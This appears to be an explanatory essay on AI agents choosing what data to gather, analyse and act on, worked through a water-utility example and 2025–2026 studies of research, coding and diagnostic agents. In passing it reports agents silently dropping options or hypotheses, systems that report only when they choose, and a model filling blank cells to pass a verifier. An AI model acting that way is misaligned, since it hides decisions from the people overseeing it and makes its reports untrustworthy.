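# Letting AI systems decide what data to gather, how to analyse them and what to do

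## What it means for an AI system to direct an inquiry

An inquiry is an attempt to answer a question by collecting information. Whoever runs one chooses what to ask, which data to collect and from where, when to stop collecting, how to analyse the data, and what to do about the answer. For most of the history of computing, people made these choices and machines stored, counted and plotted the data. AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to run searches, execute code and operate other software over many steps, now make many of the choices too. An AI system directs an inquiry to the extent that it makes these choices instead of a person.

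A water utility with many old pipes might let an AI system choose which pipes to test, interpret the results and recommend replacements. One pipe might have a 20% chance of failing soon, where replacing it costs $30,000 and a burst costs $100,000. The utility could replace the pipe now, leave it alone, or pay for a test first, but many other pipes need the same crews and equipment. The utility is the principal, meaning the person or organisation the system works for.

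### Four functions and a missing one

Engineers who study how people work with machines have a standard list of the functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*). At the utility, acquiring information means picking pipes and getting readings from them, and analysing it means estimating from each reading how likely the pipe is to fail. A person or a machine then decides whether to replace the pipe or leave it, and a crew digs up the pipes to be replaced.

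Each function can be manual, automatic or anything in between, and one system can automate each to a different degree. The utility's system is highly automated for acquisition and analysis, partly automated for the decision, where it makes a recommendation, and manual for the digging. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge such an arrangement first by how it affects the performance of the people in it, and only then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put people's performance first because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work, so designers cannot treat it as simply replacing a person with a machine.

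The model starts after somebody has posed the question, so it leaves out how the question is chosen, which matters here. "Which pipes should we replace this year?" and "How do we lose less water?" sound similar, but the second might lead the utility to lower the pressure at night and test no pipes. An AI system that can reword the question has more influence than one that only performs the four functions, however well.

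### Ten levels, and the ninth in particular

The idea of a scale between manual and automatic goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were writing against a popular notion that a system was either automated or it wasn't, and they never meant the scale as design guidance. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the condensed version that most people cite. In paraphrase:

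1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It lays out the full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if it decides to.
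10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

From level 7 upwards the system acts without approval, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person gets to know. At level 8, an engineer who suspects that the system has been neglecting the east side of town can ask and will get an answer. At level 9, the system tells the engineer only if it decides the matter is worth reporting, so an engineer who receives no report cannot tell whether the east side has been neglected.

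Current research agents can work this way at particular steps, even if nobody chose level 9 for them. *Atlas* (2026), a study of agents on long research tasks, reports that one participant saw an agent drop promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another described points where the agent had five options and took one without saying so. All the participants delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions served their question, and less when they couldn't. These are users' own accounts, and they don't establish how often agents make such hidden decisions. But when an agent did lay out its options with reasons, one participant took its top recommendation 80% of the time. That is nominally level 4 behaviour, but it is where formal authority (the recognised right to decide) can start to separate from real authority (effective control over the decision, whoever formally approves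 it).

Johnson and his co-authors make two criticisms of the scale. First, a computer that fetches options seems to have less power than one that selects among them, but if it filters what it fetches and the person has no other way of finding out what the options were, they ask who really holds the power. A utility engineer choosing freely from a shortlist of three pipes is at level 3 and may have very little say. Second, the original table described computer help with "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole systems. An inquiry contains hundreds of such steps, so giving the whole inquiry one number doesn't mean much.

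### Who chooses the data

AI-directed information gathering is better defined by who makes the choices. Gathering is AI-directed when an AI system chooses which data to seek, where to get them and when to stop. If a person makes those choices, it is human-directed, even if a machine fetches every item. The question, the analysis and the action are separate choices, and either a person or an AI system can make each of them, so it helps to consider each one separately.

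Every machine follows some procedure that people set up, so "chooses" needs a test. A workable test is that those people made the choice if, before any data came in, they could have written down what the system would collect and when it would finish.

| | Question | Data and sources | Stopping rule | Analysis | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | People | People | People | People | People, through a fixed rule |
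| Survey with a fixed sampling plan | People | People | People | People | People |
| Search engine | Person | Shared | Person | Person | Person |
| Research agent that writes its own queries | Person | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| Laboratory system that picks its next experiment | People | System, from a permitted range | System, or a budget set by people | Mostly the system | System runs the experiments, people use the result |

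A thermostat is fully automatic but doesn't direct an inquiry, because its readings change the heating and never what it measures next. Software that runs a survey can also draw the sample and dial the numbers without choosing what data to gather, since the plan fixes the procedure and leaves only the random draw to chance. The software would be directing the inquiry if it stopped surveying a district because the early answers from there looked uninteresting.

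Search engines are hard to classify. The person words the query, decides which results to open and decides when to stop, so the gathering is human-directed on two counts out of three. But few people read past the first results they see, and the ranking determines which results those are, as with the filtered shortlist.

A research agent is a clear case of an AI system directing what data to gather. Someone might ask it whether a certain pipe material becomes brittle with age. The agent writes a query, reads some of the results, writes a different query based on what it read, and at some point treats the evidence as sufficient, so nobody could have listed its sources beforehand.

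Unlike a survey, the laboratory system chooses which data to gather, even if engineers wrote the formula that picks the next experiment (say, "try the mixture whose result is hardest to predict"). The engineers chose the criterion, but the mixture it picks on the fortieth run depends on thirty-nine results that nobody had seen when they wrote it, and on the model the system fitted to those results. The system has less choice here than the research agent did, and the definition treats that difference as one of degree. Who decides when to stop also varies. If people allow two hundred runs and the system always uses them all, people set the stopping rule, but if the system may quit at ninety because further runs look pointless, it sets the rule itself within their limit.

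It helps to distinguish gathering data from using tools. An agent that works through somebody else's checklist of ten databases uses many tools but directs very little of the inquiry. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list ten decisions in an agent's workflow. They separate choosing what to inspect next from choosing which tool to use, and judging that the evidence is sufficient from judging that a finished result is correct.

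### Automation, delegation, autonomy

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A thermostat fits this definition without exercising any judgement.

Delegation is a relation between a principal and whoever acts for it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as transferring the authority to execute a task, and contrasts older automated systems, which follow predefined workflows, with agents, which have to interpret vague instructions and so get more discretion. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that proper delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. The difference matters because a water utility can quickly give a program the authority to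 choose which pipes to work on, but it is much less clear how the program could be accountable for a flooded street.

Autonomy describes a system's relation to a task, and Johnson and colleagues distinguish two senses of it. Self-sufficiency means operating without outside help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Self-directedness means freedom from outside control, and NASA's engineers gave their Mars rover very little of it. A robot that crawls a mile of water main unaided, along a route an engineer drew, is self-sufficient but hardly self-directed. A program that chooses which pipes to inspect but needs a human crew to take every reading is self-directed but hardly self-sufficient. AI-directed information gathering depends on self-directedness, which can't be inferred from how impressive a system's hardware is.

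More freedom for a machine does not have to mean less control for people. Tomašev and colleagues treat autonomy and monitoring as separate axes, so a delegate could have wide latitude while being monitored continuously. Shneiderman (2020) goes further and rejects the single scale from human control to computer autonomy, arguing that designers should aim for high levels of both. This is persuasive for carrying out actions, since a machine can dig by itself while somebody holds a stop button. It is less persuasive for acquiring information, because an engineer can watch every test a system runs on a set of pipes, with full power to halt it, and still learn nothing about the condition of the pipes the system chose not to test.

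### All of one function, or some of all four

Suppose the utility is choosing between two designs. In the first, the system controls acquisition completely. It picks the pipes, orders the tests and decides when to stop, then hands the readings to engineers, who do everything else. In the second, the system contributes to all four functions but completes none of them alone. It proposes pipes to test, drafts an interpretation, recommends replacements and fills in the work orders, and an engineer must confirm each step.

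The two designs might be equally "automated" when averaged over the four functions, but they can go wrong quite differently. Under the first design, the engineers work independently, but on readings they had no part in choosing. If the system has skipped the pipes under the hospital, careful analysis of the other readings won't recover the missing data. Under the second design, a person could catch that mistake at the start and has three more chances to catch others. But each check starts from something the system has already prepared, and an engineer with forty confirmations to complete in a morning may check very little. People also keep different skills in practice under each design.

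An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the effect of delegating several functions together may not be the sum of their separate effects. They had a general language model hand single decisions to Jev, a specialised model for short, bounded judgements. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, letting Jev verify the finished work raised the success rate of a weaker general model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered the success rate of a stronger one, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one failure, Jev rejected a sheet with deliberately blank cells, and the main model then filled them with the word "Keep". Gains from handing over single decisions also failed to predict the gains from combining them. Because both parties were AI systems, the experiment is only suggestive about handing decisions from people to machines. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a utility could test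 each function separately and then assume the whole chain will work.

### Where the line runs in 2026

Coding offers the best evidence of who makes the decisions, because agents do so much of their work there and leave detailed logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session, classify them as planning or execution, and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered the goal, the general approach and the test for being finished, while execution decisions covered details such as which files to edit and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

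People mostly choose the question and set much of the stopping rule, since the test for being finished is part of planning. Claude does much of the information gathering. A typical prompt sets off around ten actions, such as reading files and running commands, which the person doesn't usually specify. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, the number rose to about 16.

People who know a subject well tend to delegate more work with each instruction. Prompts from people whom the classifier rated as novices at the task led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while experts' prompts led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher succeeded with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of novice sessions.

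The 70/20 split deserves some caution. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity and where people presumably decide less. The split also doesn't measure how much each decision mattered. And a model reading transcripts can count only the choices that show up in them, so it would probably miss the silent forks from the *Atlas* interviews.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. On the old scale, they are moving away from level 5, where a person approves each action, towards letting the agent act and stepping in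 when something looks wrong.

Both studies come from the company that sells the product. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) was done outside the company and covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging, mostly early adopters. Agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of sessions, and people wrote all of it in 25%. The share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers still corrected, complained or interrupted in half of all turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,579 sessions, found that developers rarely specify a task up front and leave much of the comprehension and validation to the agent. This work involves acquiring and analysing information, and is easy to overlook when counting only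 who wrote the code.

People are also handing over larger tasks. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, the share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026 (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts that share at 25.6% of sampled individual users by May. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it hard to follow any one of them step by step.

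AI systems may take over planning as well. Anthropic tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

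## Choosing which data to collect

Data are worth paying for if they might change what somebody does. The value of information is how much a decision maker's expected result improves from seeing a piece of data before deciding. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, credit the definition to Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, who published it in 1966. In symbols:

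VoI(X) = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ EU(a | x) − maxₐ EU(a)

X is what someone might observe, x is one possible result, and P(x) is its probability. EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, meaning the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The last term is the highest expected utility available from choosing an action now. The sum is the average expected utility of seeing the result first and then choosing the best action for it. If the data cost money, their price is subtracted from the total.

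Ten years before Howard, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much its result reduces uncertainty on average, regardless of how the result will be used. His measure can differ from Howard's. A test that distinguishes two kinds of corrosion may reduce uncertainty a lot, but the water utility gains nothing from it if the crew would replace the pipe either way. Howard's measure is the better guide for a utility with crews to schedule, while Lindley's suits open-ended research, where nobody can list the decisions that will depend on the result.

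### What the pipe test is worth

Without a test, leaving the pipe has an expected cost of $20,000 (a 20% chance of a $100,000 burst) and replacing it costs $30,000, so the utility should leave it. Suppose a test flags 90% of failing pipes and clears 80% of sound ones. Out of 100 such pipes, 20 are failing and 80 are sound, and the test flags 18 of the failing ones and 16 of the sound ones. A flagged pipe therefore has an 18 in 34 chance of failing, about 53%, and the utility should replace it. Only two of the 66 pipes the test clears are failing, so the utility should leave those alone.

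Replacing 34 pipes costs $1,020,000 and two bursts cost $200,000, an average of $12,200 per pipe tested. Without the test, the expected cost is $20,000 per pipe, so the test is worth $7,800 per pipe before subtracting its price. A perfect test would let the utility replace exactly the 20 failing pipes, at an average of $6,000 per pipe tested. That is $14,000 less than the expected cost without a test, so information about the condition of one of these pipes can't be worth more than that.

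### A test that the system never orders

Suppose an AI system decides whether to order the test, and its objective omits the harm to residents, such as flooded basements and days without water. It then puts the cost of a burst at $40,000, roughly what the utility itself would pay, instead of $100,000.

| Expected cost | Burst counted as $100,000 | Burst counted as $40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test, leave the pipe | $20,000 | $8,000 |
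| Test flags the pipe, leave it | $52,900 | $21,200 |
| Test clears the pipe, leave it | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Replace the pipe, in any case | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Value of the test | $7,800 | $0 |

Even if the test flagged the pipe, the system would leave it as it is, because a 53% chance of losing $40,000 means an expected loss of $21,200, less than a certain cost of $30,000. Since no result would change its choice, the system won't pay anything for the test.

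A system with the wrong objective can fail to collect useful data before it makes any decision that looks wrong. An engineer reviewing the file would see an untested pipe with a 20% chance of failing and a recommendation to leave it, which is also the right choice for an untested pipe by the utility's own figures. The engineer could check every recommendation against the data on file and find no mistakes, while the utility lost $7,800 per pipe, less the price of the test.

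One way to expose the problem is to test some randomly chosen pipes anyway and give the system the results. It would then recommend leaving alone pipes that have a 53% chance of failing, and an engineer would probably notice.

Counting too much harm can have the same effect as counting too little. With these figures, the test is worthless to any system that puts the harm from a burst below about $56,700. It is also worthless to one that puts the harm above $990,000, because that system would replace even the pipes that the test cleared. The system with the $40,000 figure would still gather some data, since it would pay up to $2,000 for a perfect test, whereas the utility would pay up to $14,000. A reviewer who found a few cheap, accurate tests in the files might assume that the system was ordering tests sensibly.

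### When free evidence can hurt

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that free information is harmless at worst. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

The proof rests on the fact that anyone who sees a result can still ignore it. If they take the same action whatever the result, they do exactly as well on average as if they had taken it without looking. Choosing the best action for each result can't do worse than that, and it does better if there is some chance that the result would change the choice. This is why the formula for the value of information never gives a negative number. Good's argument needs several premises:

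- The decision maker chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, both before and after seeing the evidence.
- On seeing a result, they move to the probabilities that they already assigned conditional on that result.
- The observation is free, in trouble and delay as well as money.
- Making the observation doesn't change the facts that determine which action will turn out well.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions. Everyday cases where one of the premises fails are easy to find. For example, a person who finds out about their own surprise party has received free and accurate information that makes the party worse.

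The list also implicitly assumes that the same party gathers the evidence, acts on it and bears the consequences. When an AI system gathers evidence and acts on it for a principal with different goals, Good's proof still applies to the system but not to the principal.

Suppose a much older pipe has an 80% chance of failing. The system that counts a burst as $40,000 would replace it, since the expected loss of $32,000 is more than the $30,000 cost of replacement. The utility would replace it too. Then a contractor offers the same test for free. If the test clears the pipe, the chance of failure drops to one in three, and the system leaves the pipe in the ground. This costs $13,300 on average by the system's count but $33,300 by the utility's, which is more than a replacement. Overall, the free test lowers the system's expected cost from $30,000 to $26,000 but raises the utility's from $30,000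 to $30,800. The utility would therefore be better off on average if the system never saw the result, even though the test is as accurate as advertised and its result is honestly reported.

Leaving the decision to an engineer fixes this particular failure, because the engineer would replace the pipe whatever the test showed. But the engineer then has to update correctly on what the system reports, taking into account how it chose what to measure. What the engineer should infer from a reading depends on whether the system picked the pipe at random, because earlier readings looked bad, or because it expected a result that would persuade the engineer. Good's second premise is hard to satisfy for someone who doesn't know how the system chose.

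### Reading an agent's data needs off a diagram

Engineers can sometimes tell which data are useless to a system without knowing any of its numbers. Everitt and colleagues represent the system's decision in a causal influence diagram, which has one point for each relevant fact, one for the decision and one for each goal, with arrows running from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the system knows that fact when it chooses.

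The first step in checking whether a fact has value to the agent is to add an arrow from the fact to the decision. The second is to suppose that the agent already knows everything else it observes and which action it will take. If the fact could still provide information about a goal that the action can affect, it may be valuable. If not, it is worthless to that agent, whatever the probabilities and payoffs.

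Whether a fact is informative about the goal depends on the paths that connect them. If one thing leads to another through an intermediate step, knowing that step blocks the path. Knowing the common cause of two things also blocks the path between them, but knowing their common effect opens one. For example, if a leak has two possible independent causes, learning about one gives no information about the other until you know that there is a leak.

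Earlier researchers had shown that this check never rules out a fact that has value. Everitt and colleagues proved that a check based on the diagram alone can't safely rule out any more facts, because each fact that remains is valuable under some set of numbers that fits the diagram. The proof applies only to a single decision and to facts that the decision doesn't influence.

Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, which affects the quality of their education, which affects their grades. Gender affects none of these, so knowing an applicant's school helps the university predict grades but knowing their gender doesn't.

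The same check works on the utility's system. A home dialysis machine needs running water, so whether someone on a street uses one is relevant to the harm a burst would do, but hardly to the repair bill. If the system's goals leave out harm to residents, the diagram has no path from the dialysis machine to any of those goals, and the system has no reason to look the fact up, whatever the numbers are. By contrast, a reading from the pipe test is relevant to the repair bill, so the diagram leaves open that the test is valuable, and it was worthless only because of the particular numbers. Reading the diagram can therefore catch some omissions before anyone runs the system, but it can't show that a goal has been given too little weight.

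### Ordering tests for patients

Doctors have to decide which data to collect about every patient. The Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in choosing data. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

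A second language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the first party explicitly asks for. In early trials it answered "not available" when a test wasn't in the file, which revealed that the test was irrelevant to the case. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result instead. Each physician visit costs $300, and test prices come from a US health system's price list.

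| Who chose the questions and tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a simulated panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a simulated panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several simulated panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 are old OpenAI models. In the panel, one model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, the third argues against the leading theory, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

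Adding a budgeted panel to o3 left its accuracy about the same and cut the bill to less than a third. Nori and colleagues read cases where o3 alone and the unbudgeted panel disagreed, and concluded that o3 alone seemed to "lack a theory of information value". It ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases under consideration, rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar.

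Asking a person is often the cheapest test available. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

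Reducing uncertainty per dollar is closer to Lindley's measure than to Howard's, but the scoring also slightly reflects Howard's because it accepts an imprecise diagnosis if the treatment would be largely the same. A test that distinguishes between two diseases with the same treatment raises the cost without improving the score.

The gap between machines and physicians is less informative than it looks. The 21 physicians were all generalists, they couldn't look anything up or consult a colleague, and they worked on only the 56 most recent cases. More importantly for the choice of data, none of the patients was healthy. A system that orders many tests will sometimes diagnose disease in healthy people, and this benchmark cannot penalise those errors.

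### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured what the chosen experiments achieved, whereas the earlier tests of Claude's research judgement compared its next step with a human researcher's. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code and reports the results. Using the same coding agent for every participant separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

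Every attempt gets 40 hours of work on one H100, an Nvidia AI processor, and experiments run one at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem without AI help, and used the best attempt as the standard. If that expert took 20 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so recent models have improved mostly by reaching good results with fewer experiments.

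The models were still worse than experts at accounting for random variation, which matters a great deal when gathering data. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Although a repeat tries nothing new, it is hard to tell an improvement from luck without one. Fable also rarely abandoned an idea partway through, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment, while humans usually made one change at a time.

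Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. Someone who can already predict a result gains little from running the experiment, so this is close to asking a model to estimate the value of information. The models' errors have fallen about halfway from the error of a naive guess (that the score will be the same as last time) to the minimum that random variation allows. Giving a model more time to think between experiments may also help. When one setup required this, Opus 5.0 wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling a run. The setup raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

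All the main problems came with a clear score that the system could check as it worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own substitute measure. Opus 5.0 often built it from public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly used part of its own training data, and these substitutes often predicted the real score poorly. A utility that asks a system to "lose less water" also leaves it to construct a measure, and that measure then determines which data seem worth collecting.

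### Searching a database with almost no plan

Anthropic gave Claude far more freedom in a search for new enzymes that it announced in September 2026. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. In a single brief, scientists told Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks during the search. Starting with about 200,000 groups of enzymes, they scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

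The finding that made the news came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system's function is unknown, and nobody has shown that it edits anything.

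Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre kept unpublished drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account and calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He doesn't allege deliberate copying, but thinks it more plausible that people's knowledge and direction shaped the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. According to The New York Times, Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

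Other scientists disagreed about how much credit the machine deserves. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that such systems do well at "grunt work" when experts orchestrate them. He also pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the change was real, because an agent given a broad direction had judged for itself what mattered in the data.

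These views are easier to reconcile if we separate the choice of question from the choice of data. People chose the class of enzyme and the database, and it takes expertise to know that this was a promising place to look. If Mestre is right about hidden direction, it could easily have entered through the brief. But nobody could have specified in advance that an agent would read that stretch of DNA, so according to the published account, the agents directed the data gathering within the brief.

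Agents that find their own data are less dependable when a task requires complete data. In a case study that Anthropic published on agents in biology, a team asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a retrieval tool that follows fixed rules. Missed records were acceptable in the enzyme search, where one good find was enough, but they aren't in a survey of every known strain of a virus.

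*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents for data analysis, uses the term "silent failure" for a run that finishes without an error message but gives a wrong or incomplete result. These failures are easy to overlook, and relying on the wrong evidence is one common cause. The review lists four unsolved problems that let them persist, one of which is that agents fail to ask for clarification.

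### Choosing physical experiments

Repeating a database search takes very little effort, but a laboratory has to make and test whatever an AI system selects. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the models got a long prompt, internet access and up to 12,500 H100 GPU-hours in a 48-hour session. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design software and screened the candidates. This screening amounted to choosing experiments, because it determined which proteins were worth making.

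For one target, a regulatory protein called RBX1, 40% of the designs from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model worked, compared with 3.7% of those from human entrants in an earlier competition. These are the company's figures, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The human entrants may have had much less computing power, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better judgement about which designs to test. Whatever the cause, a higher hit rate means fewer wasted experiments.

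A self-driving laboratory, like the one in the previous section, goes further by using each result to choose the next experiment. This increases the potential gain, because a surprising result can redirect the rest of the budget, but it also increases the potential loss, because the system may misread an early result and spend the rest of the budget following it up.

### Costs that fall on other people

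Good's proof assumes that an observation is free, but collecting data that are free to the system may place a heavy burden on someone else. Nori and colleagues used the price of tests as a rough proxy for all their burdens, and acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider invasiveness, risk, discomfort and waiting. A system that considered only price would treat a blood draw and a biopsy as equally burdensome if they were priced the same.

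Suppose the pipe test costs the utility $2,000 and requires cutting off the water to 200 homes for an afternoon, which each household would pay $30 to avoid. A system that counts the full cost of a burst but ignores the interruption calculates a net gain of $5,800 and orders the test. Including the $6,000 burden on residents turns that gain into a loss of $200. Leaving residents out of the cost of testing therefore makes the system test too much, whereas leaving them out of the cost of a burst made it test too little. As a result, the number of tests alone doesn't show whether the system gives residents' interests proper weight.

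The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. Water meters that report every few minutes would help to find leaks, but they would also reveal when a household is asleep or away on holiday. If a system's objective includes no penalty for collecting these readings, the system has a reason to collect them whenever they might be useful and no reason not to. Making it better at choosing data won't protect the residents, because collecting the readings is already a good choice under that objective. Somebody has to add privacy to the objective or forbid the collection.

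Laws against discrimination sometimes restrict the use of information such as an applicant's sex, accepting a possible loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness to the people being judged. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz uses Good's proof to defend the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, then discusses its apparent conflict with such rules.

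They are also harder to apply to a system that finds its own data. In the grade-prediction example, the predictor responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs, because race affects which school an applicant attends. Everitt and colleagues show that hiding the school removes that response. But by their own criterion, hiding the school also makes race valuable to the predictor, since none of its remaining inputs blocks the path from race to grades. A predictor with a fixed list of inputs cannot add race to them, but an agent that chooses its own sources would have an incentive to look for race, or for a proxy such as postcode.

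## How the system's choices distort its own data

A system can have the right objective, with every resident's costs in it, and still gather misleading data. If past results decide where it looks next, they also decide what it never sees, and its estimates can be wrong even when every reading is correct. People often confuse four versions of this problem:

| Problem | What happens | At the water utility |
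| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective labels | Outcomes are visible only for the cases that somebody selected | Once a crew replaces a pipe, nobody can find out whether it would have burst |
| Adaptive-sampling bias | Early results decide how much more data each option gets, which biases the averages | A district where the first inspection finds a leak gets the next inspection too |
| Performative prediction | Acting on a prediction changes the outcome | The system predicts a burst, the utility lowers the pressure, and the pipe holds |
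| Interference with sensors or sources | The system changes the readings but not the facts | The system lowers the pressure only while the leak detectors are listening |

Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors set out the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that name. Bail is a common example. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes software that predicts whether defendants would commit misconduct, such as missing court, if a judge released them before trial. Its developers can check these predictions only for defendants whom judges released. Judges may also have noticed things that aren't in the file, so the defendants they jailed could differ from those they released in ways that aren't recorded in the data.

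The utility's data have the same gap. If crews replace every pipe that hums, there will be no record of a humming pipe bursting, and a system trained on those records could learn to treat humming as a sign that a pipe is sound.

### Two districts and three inspections

Suppose half the pipes leak in each of two districts, A and B, so inspecting a random pipe finds a leak with probability 0.5. The system doesn't know this. It inspects one pipe in each district, then sends a third inspection to the district with the higher result, tossing a coin if they tie. Its estimate for a district is the share of inspections there that found a leak. The first two inspections have four equally likely outcomes:

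| Where the first inspections find a leak | Where the third one goes | Expected estimate for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A only | A | 0.75 |
| B only | B | 0 |
| Both | A or B, by coin | 0.875 |
| Neither | A or B, by coin | 0.125 |

The estimates for A and B each average 0.4375, although the true rate in both districts is 0.5. If only A's first inspection finds a leak, A gets another inspection, which finds a leak half the time, so its estimate ends at 1 or 0.5 and averages 0.75. If only B's finds a leak, A gets no more inspections and its estimate stays at 0. If both find one, a coin toss decides which district is inspected next. A's estimate stays at 1 if B is chosen and averages 0.75 if A is chosen, for an overall average of 0.875. If neither finds one, A's estimate stays at 0 if B is chosen and averages 0.25 if A is chosen, for an overall average of 0.125. These four cases are equally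 likely, and their average is 0.4375. The same calculation applies to B.

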